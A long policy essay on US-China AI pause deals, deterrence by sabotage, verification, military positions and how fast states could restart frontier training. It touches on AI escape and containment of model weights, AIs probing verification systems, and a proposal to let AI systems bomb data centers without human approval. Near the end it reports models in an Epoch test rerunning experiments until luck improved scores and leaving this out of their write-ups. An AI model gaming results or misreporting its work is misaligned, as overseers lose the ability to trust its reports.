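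The authors expect to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because of better lie detectors and ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets. One of them thought such lie detectors were about two-thirds likely under the scenario's conditions, but added that the case for Plan A did not depend on them. The authors also think governments would very likely discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without the new technology.

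Earlier treaties make 50% look like a reasonable estimate of the risk of breakdown. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that START and New START together lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, while the Iran deal barely lasted two years. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two, because by then it might have collapsed, or hardware might have improved so much that a university could train a dangerous model.

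If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 7% a year. A deal that took effect at the start of 2030 would then have about a 19% chance of failing by 2033 and a further 31% chance of failing between 2033 and 2040, so most of the risk would come after the largest growth in compute.

### Dry tinder

Plan A would pause progress in methods just before an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, but it would keep adding compute that would speed up the explosion if the deal failed. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city, and the explosion to a fire at the gates.

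The calculation uses the project's growth rates, under which compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply the total by about 125. Another year of fivefold growth, followed by six years near the middle of the 25% to 100% range, then multiplies it by about 80. Forethought rounds both figures to 100 and applies the estimate that ten times the compute makes an explosion five times as fast.

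| Start of year | World compute (2030 = 1) | Speed of an explosion (2030 = 1) | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 625 | 14 hours |

The figures for 2040 are much less certain than those for 2033. Depending on growth after 2034, the speed-up by 2040 could be from about 240 to 1,600 times. The fivefold rule would also have to hold while compute grew ten-thousandfold, and some experiments take time however many chips a team has. But even two weeks would be alarming, since the IAEA's strictest goal for detecting diverted nuclear material is one month.

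A project that kept such an explosion secret for a week might gain a decisive lead, which increases the temptation to cheat first. More companies and countries would also be able to start one as the 2030s went on. By adding compute, Plan A makes a hidden stock of 500,000 chips less important but a member that defects with its declared data centers far more dangerous.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the deal. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion is coming anyway and is 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it 100 times as fast cannot do much more harm. But if the risk of extinction is 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, Plan A could create the explosion it was meant to control.

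### Whether the threat of destruction would work

Plan A relies on the threat of mutual destruction to keep anyone from using the extra compute, so a government would have to notice a violation within days. If it took longer, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied its new model elsewhere before losing its data centers. Astral Codex Ten describes network connections so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, with guards searching people for storage drives. These measures might contain an AI that wanted to escape. A government that controlled some of the guards would have a better chance of getting a model out, although its rival's auditors would also be on site.

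Verification would have to be extremely accurate. A reader of *AI 2040* said the plan's standard was 99.99% confidence that inspectors had verified 99.9% of compute. If that standard still applied in 2040, the unverified 0.1% could be ten times the world's total compute in 2030. A defector could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the verification system. Forethought proposes building safeguards into AIs worldwide to stop them from doing this.

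Even a government that detected cheating in time might not be able to destroy the violator's data centers fast enough. The violator could have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. It could also have prepared to disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops. To make this harder, Forethought suggests banning every country's forces, including America's, from the area around that country's own data centers.

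A third power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, it would presumably place some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. Neither country could then stop Europe alone, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy the data centers within Chinese reach.

Forethought worries most that a government could carry out its threat but would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Under Plan A, a government that detects cheating must destroy the other side's data centers knowing that it will probably lose its own, so fear of retaliation would protect the cheater.

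The reserve makes this worse for China. If the United States cheated in 2040 and China did nothing, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States. If each destroyed the other's data centers, China would have a tenth as much, and American engineers might already have saved their new methods. The reserve in cold storage is probably the part of the deal most attractive to the Pentagon, but it gives China a reason not to enforce the deal. Equal reserves would remove that reason, but the United States would lose the lead its reserve was meant to protect.

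The destruction would also have to go well beyond data centers. A violator that kept its chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild, so Plan A would confine these to zones that a rival could destroy. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy. A deal signed by leaders who feared superintelligence might also pass to successors who did not.

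The "continue" messages might help a little. A government that suspected cheating could withhold them for a day while it investigated, which would be much less drastic than bombing and easier to undo. But its rival would probably respond by withholding its own, and the pause would not affect a violator that had disabled the mechanism.

Someone would also have to decide that a violation had taken place. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's compute but contains no decision procedures. To prevent hesitation, Forethought tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year adds up to almost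 10% over a decade.

### What China would gain

China is well behind the United States in compute and in its ability to develop new methods. Under Plan A it would nearly catch up in compute, and the publication rule would give it the methods. If the deal then collapsed and neither side destroyed anything, China would be in a much better position to win the race. If both sides carried out their threats, China would again be well behind in compute, but it would keep the methods and probably the latest chip technology.

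Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese victory would probably put the whole world under one dictator. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship, but it would like a version that did more to preserve the current balance.

That would make China less likely to sign. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept the deal partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Cold storage is a compromise, since it lets China catch up while the deal holds but preserves an American advantage in case the deal fails. That advantage would be only in chips, however, because American engineers would have spent up to ten years publishing what they knew.

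### Freezing hardware instead

Forethought leans toward doing the reverse at first. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If the deal failed, much less compute would be available for an intelligence explosion. The drawback is that models with human-readable reasoning would be less capable at the start, and developers would have to move to neuralese sooner.

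Covert projects would also benefit more from leaks. Forethought would try to limit this by improving security and favoring methods that work only with very large amounts of compute. Licensed projects could also design their software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on other hardware.

Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but prefers to start by freezing hardware, partly because this keeps options open. Governments that froze hardware could add chips later if they found they could not trust models that reasoned in neuralese. Governments that began by adding chips would have to destroy valuable data centers and factories to change course, and would be very reluctant to do so.

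Plan A prefers chips for almost the same reason, which is that people can destroy a chip but cannot unlearn a method. Destroying the chips is physically possible, but Forethought is probably right that governments would be unwilling to do it. Extra compute is reversible only if leaders would give up most of their economy to remove it. A government that doubts they would has good reason to start with a freeze, unless it is more worried about leaks to covert projects.

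*AI 2040* treats the question as open. In the discussion of the scenario, someone who had worked on its release preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily while letting methods advance, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years. A co-author replied that this was among about five plans competitive with the authors' own.

Another reader, who proposed dismantling the entire chip industry, estimated that rebuilding it and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. One author thought this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, apart from the worry about covert projects. The reader answered that Plan A might be more vulnerable to them, because a government that secretly had a superior AI could seize a few percent of the huge declared clusters and use the robots already built. Without those clusters and robots, it would have to build its own, and others would probably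 notice.

In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) called for equally detailed scenarios of rival plans, because nobody had yet worked one out in as much depth. A hardware freeze may therefore have serious problems that nobody has looked for.

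## The case that defense establishments would refuse even with a reserve

In return for stopping training, each plan so far offers defense ministries a stock of chips, inspectors who might catch a cheater, or the power to destroy a rival's data centers. Some writers doubt that any such offer would be enough. If the first country to build much stronger AI could keep its lead permanently, a country that paused training and planned to resume later might resume too late to catch up.

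### How a short lead could become permanent

Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, starting from fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year.

The country that owned the team could use it to develop weapons. A country with what Hendrycks and colleagues call *subnuclear dominance* might wreck a rival's power grid and communications with one cyberattack, but it would still have to fear the rival's nuclear missiles. A *strategic monopoly* would remove that threat, perhaps because the country could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher or shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a lead could last for years or indefinitely.

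Suppose a complying state detects a violation and restarts three months behind the violator. At an ordinary pace, it has missed three months of progress. If AI-run research has made the violator ten times as fast, it has missed the equivalent of 30 months. But if the violator left it alone, the complying state would still reach the same point three months after the violator did, so speed alone does not make a lead permanent. The violator would also have to use those three months to stop the complying state from catching up, for instance by disabling its data centers.

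If a violator could do that, a reserve would be worth very little. In the earlier invented example, the reserve cut the loss from 90 units to 30, so a defense ministry could accept a 25% chance of failure instead of 10%. If the lead were permanent, the reserve might cut the loss only to 85, and the ministry could accept only about a 10.5% chance.

A more modest version of the argument does not depend on a superweapon. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better methods, and better models help build their successors. The company thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. It adds that a government could field a new AI capability in weeks.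 Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these controls would hold back, so its forecast deserves some caution.

### Why both the leader and the follower might refuse

A pause would keep the United States from using its lead while Chinese developers studied what American companies had already done. China would object for nearly the opposite reason. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place.

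A reserve has trouble meeting both objections. Anthropic cites an estimate that under stricter export controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If both countries then paused and kept their chips, China would restart with about 9% as much compute as the United States. Equal reserves would fix that but, as with Plan A's cold storage, would eliminate the American lead.

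Chinese strategists also have a historical reason to be wary. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, columnist Mark Beall describes telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The remark suggests how an agreement between rivals might look to the weaker one, though it is only one person's comment and not a statement of policy.

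### What the Pentagon has said and done

On January 9, 2026, the US defense secretary signed a memo ordering the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Singh (2026) points out in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* that the memo takes an AI arms race for granted. The race comes up in passing, in an instruction to design systems whose parts the military can replace quickly enough to stay ahead. Singh objects that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, and that the companies supplying the numbers profit from the race.

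The US military already depends on frontier models. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven platform, in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's own AI service, GenAI.mil, had that many users in one week in September.

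The Pentagon has also refused to let a supplier restrict how it uses AI. Anthropic wanted extra safeguards on military uses of its models, and after talks broke down, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a California judge ruled in its favor, while a second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers by September 10. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it needed to use AI software for all lawful purposes and "in an unconstrained way". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

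This dispute was about who decides how the American military uses its models, so it is weaker evidence on whether the military would accept a limit that also bound China.

Michael was equally dismissive of warnings about AI itself. That week Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, had written in a post with more than 150 million views that AI insiders believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Michael called such fears a "doom loop" and said that the market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms.

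Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development a few days later. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the call, but the Pentagon did not. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that AI is a race the United States cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026). President Trump took the same side and said people would stay in control of advanced AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal disagreed, arguing that an AI that breaks out and damages other systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organization. A week later, the Pentagon's top AI officer told reporters that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reported.

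The idea was received more warmly outside government. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) described how far most institutions, including governments, have fallen behind the technology. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two countries to discuss a slower pace at their September talks. Axios reported that when Amodei proposed legislation in November, the presidential adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they govern.

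The White House preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29 it announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported that six companies agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither the order nor the accord caps the size of a training run.

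### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Few analysts expected much from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) called a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the gravest risks.

The outcome was close to that. The two presidents extended their trade truce by two months and set up an "incident line" for AI emergencies. García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither government intended to slow down.

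In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that military decisions involving AI should include humans, and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In an earlier joint statement, which Brookings describes as terse but striking, the US and Chinese presidents pledged to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

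Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI. A military could keep a person in every decision while its country trained larger models every month, so neither shows whether generals would accept a pause in training.

Chinese views on a pause are harder to establish. A May commentary by CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, describes American export controls as "technological containment", but a broadcaster does not speak for the defense ministry. Anthropic reports that strategists in the People's Liberation Army see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually overtake the American military. It also reports that the army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. These are an American company's claims about a rival power, though they are consistent with a military that wants more AI.

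No defense ministry, American or Chinese, is known to have stated a view on keeping a reserve under a pause. The Pentagon's officials were responding to calls for American companies to slow down, and someone who rejects unilateral disarmament might or might not accept a verified limit on both sides. The Joint Chiefs set their conditions in 1963 because a president had a treaty for them to consider, and nobody has publicly asked their successors about a comparable AI agreement.

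### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary pause to fail. Its supporters want training to stop once models show dangerous abilities such as hacking, but militaries want those abilities. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so both would continue. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without force behind it would also fail.

They propose that states rely on the threat of sabotage, which they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A government that saw a rival heading for a strategic monopoly would disrupt the project before it finished, starting with the least violent methods:

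1. Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil training runs, steal the model's weights or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy data centers or the power plants that feed them.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The arrangement could be easier for a defense ministry to accept than any pause because neither side needs to sign anything or give up any chips. It relies on the vulnerability of the rival's data centers. Data centers above ground have no defense against hypersonic missiles, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Attackers would also have years to interfere with construction.

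Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to maintain the standoff. They say governments should tell each other what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The precedent for not fortifying them is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which kept each side vulnerable to the other's missiles. A state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to admit inspectors, who could confirm that a data center was only serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, and think states could use the time to work out how to verify a better arrangement.

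A serious weakness of this plan is that a country can replace what it loses. If its stock of chips tripled every year, losing 90% of them would set the stock back by only about two years. The government could also give the surviving chips to its leading project. If that project had been using a tenth of the country's chips and the attack destroyed nine-tenths of them, it would then have as many as before. Other users would suffer, but frontier research might hardly slow down. The project's methods would also survive the bombing.

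An attacker could do more lasting damage by destroying the chip factories. But most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, so an attack would do harm well beyond the rival, and China would lose a source of chips that it still obtains by indirect routes. Attacks on factories also work best early, before the chips are installed, when a government has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify a war.

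The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model for covert sabotage, fits this pattern. It wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Natanz around 2010. Iran replaced them within months and later built a much larger program.

Secrecy is another problem, because a threat deters only if the rival knows about it. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a victim may not notice the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage, but they also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. A government might manage both by announcing its policy and hiding its operations, though a rival that had never seen an operation succeed could reasonably doubt the threat.

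A government would be most reluctant to order the open attacks that would remove this doubt. The United States and China would each be striking a nuclear power's homeland to prevent something that might not happen. China would probably also have more targets, because American companies have more data centers, and would be less able to strike so far from home.

### Trading pressure for a mutual deal

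Salib wants an agreement that binds both the United States and China, and thinks pressure could produce one. Salib thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling", and would give up the pressure if Beijing agreed to a slower pace.

Chips are the obvious thing to restrict. According to an analysis of company plans that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have called the chip shortage one of their main constraints. A government that expected to fall further behind every year might well prefer an agreement that slowed both sides.

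Washington cannot use the same controls both to keep its lead and to secure a deal. Anthropic wants to tighten them so that the United States stays 12 to 24 months ahead. But Salib's bargain works only if Beijing believes the pressure will end when China agrees to slow down, because Chinese leaders would otherwise have little reason to sign.

China can apply pressure of its own. After the Trump administration reversed its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, Rhodium Group read the decision partly as an admission that Chinese measures such as licenses for raw materials and antitrust investigations had worked. In December 2025, Trump announced export licenses for the more powerful H200. The export controls have also been imperfect. Brookings notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable models while they were in force, and that a recent Zhipu model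 built with Huawei chips is much cheaper than comparable American ones.

Threats could also spoil the negotiations they are meant to start. Before the September summit, analysts quoted in *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang, 2026) warned that new tariffs and technology restrictions might sour the meeting. American policy is also unsettled. On December 2, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over chips and strictly enforcing the controls, but called a middle path more likely than either. A half-enforced restriction would be a weak threat because China could hope to wait it out.

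### Reasons to expect less resistance

The argument from a permanent lead assumes that the leader would use its advantage to stop everyone else, and history gives some reason to doubt that it would. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use force to stay that way, although even the pacifist Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues add that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it did not do that either. A government might be more tempted to act on an AI lead if it could disable a rival without killing many people, but its leaders would have to trust an untested weapon against a nuclear power.

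Leads in AI have also been short so far. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and rejects the idea that either side can win permanently by reaching some point first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief, common among American policymakers, that whoever first builds AI with roughly human abilities wins everything. Anthropic would reply that Chinese companies have kept up by evading export controls and copying American models, and that the gap will widen if they have to stop. A cautious defense ministry could accept this evidence and still worry, because past gaps are a poor guide to a period in which AI does most of the research.

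A government might also decide that winning the AI race is too dangerous, because its lead would be worthless if it lost control of its own AI. In May, Bessent said Trump and Xi should discuss two risks, runaway AI and the use of AI as a weapon. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

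How much danger a government will tolerate is a separate question. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A former Anthropic employee quoted in September put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was losing to a rival. Michael and Trump seem to think the risk is small. Shared fear could support an agreement only if the people who command armed forces felt it, and those in Washington have mostly played down the danger.

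Militaries have nevertheless accepted limits on weapons they valued. The American chiefs supported two test bans once they had their safeguards. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had more and destroyed 1,846, while the United States destroyed 846, so a state that is ahead in a weapon will sometimes give up more than its rival. But states can also break the agreements they sign. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program.

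Both countries could also still hit the same targets by other means after they destroyed the missiles, just as American weapons designers could move their tests underground in 1963. An AI pause would leave armed forces with a similar substitute, since they could keep using existing models and finding new uses for them. The Pentagon is still moving its classified work between suppliers and introducing AI to much of its staff, so it could gain a good deal without a stronger model. A general who regards AI as a useful tool would therefore find a pause easier to accept, but one who believes the next model could decide a war would not.

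## How quickly a state could resume frontier training

If an agreement fails, the harm to a country's defense depends largely on how long the country takes to resume frontier training. No state has stopped frontier training and then resumed it, so nobody has measured this time, but it can be estimated roughly from its components. The estimate is about four months for a country that kept its chips running and its engineers employed. A country that let its engineers go, or has chips but no building to run them in, might need around a year.

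A state that kept the weights of its best model could run it immediately, without any further training, and that model may be better than any released to the public. On December 4, Anthropic published results for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. If all training had stopped that day, the United States could still have moved past the public frontier by using a stored model. The estimates below are for training a new model.

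### How long the run itself takes

The length of a training run is its size in FLOP divided by the number of operations the chips perform each second. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from one another, so analysts often assume they reach about 40% of peak speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 145 days to complete a run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10^26 FLOP), and 500,000 would take about 29 days. Sixteen H100-equivalents, the most that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take about 2,500 years.

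A frontier model may now require less training compute than Grok 4 did. 凤凰网 reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the announcement, that total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for larger exceptions, and guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's next big run will take about 1.5 × 10^27.

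The table repeats the calculation for three sizes of run. Its national figures are based on Epoch AI's estimate that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. If the United States has 80% of them and China 8%, as Plan A assumes, a tenth of each country's total would be about 1.3 million for the United States and 130,000 for China.

| H100-equivalents in use | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
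|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 500 years | 2,500 years | 7,400 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 434 days |
| 130,000 (a tenth of China's) | 22 days | 111 days | 334 days |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 29 days | 87 days |
| 1.3 million (a tenth of America's) | 2 days | 11 days | 33 days |

The American row is optimistic, since 1.3 million chips would probably be spread over several sites and would work together less efficiently. However, H100s run about twice as fast at a lower numerical precision, which would halve all of these times if training still worked at that precision.

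China's disadvantage depends heavily on the size of the training run. It would finish a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP ten months after the United States, but would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP only about three weeks after. If McCandlish's figure is typical, a large American lead in chips would give the United States a much shorter head start in a restart than the US government might expect.

### Chips, buildings and power

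Chips that already serve users are the quickest to switch to training, because they have power and cooling and engineers know they work. A government would have to cut off the customers, and engineers would have to load the training software and check the connections between chips. This might take a few days to a few weeks in a data center designed for both serving users and training. In other data centers, engineers might have to install faster cables and network switches, which could take months.

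Stored chips need a building with enough power to run them. OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 560 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. If a powered building were ready, installing and testing the chips might take one to three months. Otherwise, the state would have to build one first, which might take four to 12 months based on Finke's figures for the fastest builders.

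Arranging power for a data center can take much longer than building it. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that a new American transmission line takes ten years on average and that the largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out past 2030. A government in a hurry would more likely take electricity from existing users, such as a large aluminum smelter, which uses about as much as 500,000 H100-equivalents. It could also keep some coal plants open past their planned retirement. In the United States, 35 gigawatts of coal plants were due to retire by the end of 2029. The fastest restart would use a site that already had a grid connection.

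Keeping such a site idle is expensive but affordable for a large state. IFP put the cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, including the chip. Over a four-year life, 500,000 chips would cost $5.6 billion a year, well under 1% of the American defense budget. Aging is a harder problem, since the hardware would be old by the end of a long pause.

### Staff, data and stored methods

Engineers who still worked together on similar problems could probably resume training within days. If they had moved to other jobs, a government would have to find them, persuade or compel them to return, and give them time to relearn the systems. xAI's history gives a rough upper limit on how long a well-funded company would need. It took about 19 months from its founding in July 2023 to release Grok 3, one of the strongest models of its day, and had to build a data center in that time. But xAI could hire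 people who had recently trained large models. After a five-year pause, nobody would have such recent experience, except from a covert project.

Organizations can lose skills without noticing. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. After production restarted, the material had defects because modern equipment removed an impurity that nobody had realized the old process depended on. AI labs keep far better records, since their methods are mostly code and each run produces detailed logs. But how to judge when to stop a failing run, or which warning signs to ignore, is probably no better documented than the Fogbank process was.

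Ordinary training text goes out of date slowly. It lacks information about events after its collection, but engineers can add newer text in weeks. Reinforcement learning environments go out of date faster. They consist of practice tasks, such as repairing a program, and software that grades the model's attempts. They can stop working when the software around them changes, and a model that can already solve every task learns little from repeating them. A state could keep its environments current during a pause, but it would have to employ people to write harder tasks for a model it had promised not to train.

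A state could use stored code and weights immediately, and training a stored model further may take less time than a full training run. Nesov infers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published curves that both companies already train existing models further, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training.

### Which step sets the pace

Engineers can clear or install chips, recall colleagues and refresh data at the same time, so preparation takes as long as the slowest of these tasks. The team must then work in sequence, trying its recipe on small runs, carrying out the main run, adding reinforcement learning and testing the result. In the table, the main run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP unless otherwise stated, and its length comes from the calculation above. Construction times come from Finke. The other figures are rough, untested allowances.

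| Starting point | Preparation | Small runs | Main run | Finishing and tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips serving users, team in place | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 4 months |
| The same, with a run of 10^26 FLOP | 1 month | 1 month | 6 days | 1 month | 3 months |
| 100,000 chips serving users, team in place | 1 month | 1 month | 5 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| 500,000 stored chips, powered building ready | 1–3 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 4–6 months |
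| 500,000 stored chips, no building | 4–12 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 7–15 months |
| 500,000 chips serving users, team dispersed | 6–12 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 9–15 months |

Doubling a well-equipped state's 500,000 chips would save only two weeks out of four months, but a state with 100,000 would gain a great deal from more chips because the main run takes up most of its time. Losing both the building and the team would cause little more delay than losing one of them, since the state could replace both at the same time. Every total restart time is well short of the two-to-three-year target in the September 2026 proposal. A treaty that left chips in service and teams intact could not reach that target by slowing the restart, so it would have to rely on a low ceiling for the permitted models.

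A reckless government could also skip the small runs and most of the tests, but it would risk wasting the main run or deploying a model its own engineers did not understand.

### Whether AI could stand in for missing researchers

A country that had lost its engineers would still have AI models, which already do a growing share of AI research. A small team from METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

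Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this model, a state that kept the same compute but lost half its researchers would progress at 68% of its old pace. If it lost 90% of them, it would progress at 28%, and three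 months of research would take almost 11 months.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many researchers AI could replace. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling, it multiplied the pace by 1.8, the same effect as having 2.9 times as many researchers. So about a third of the old staff with AI could match the whole staff without it. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli thinks, the state would need at least about half its old staff. But the formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which is least true of the few hundred people who matter most.

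During a restart, AI agents could take many of the night shifts monitoring training runs while people rebuilt the software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

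Longer projects are much harder to hand over to the agents. If a project had five consecutive tasks, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would complete it without help only about 2% of the time, so someone has to catch the failures. OpenAI wrote in its September post on research acceleration that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale a system up.

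*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could do a whole research project. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gains after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 found no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until luck produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out.

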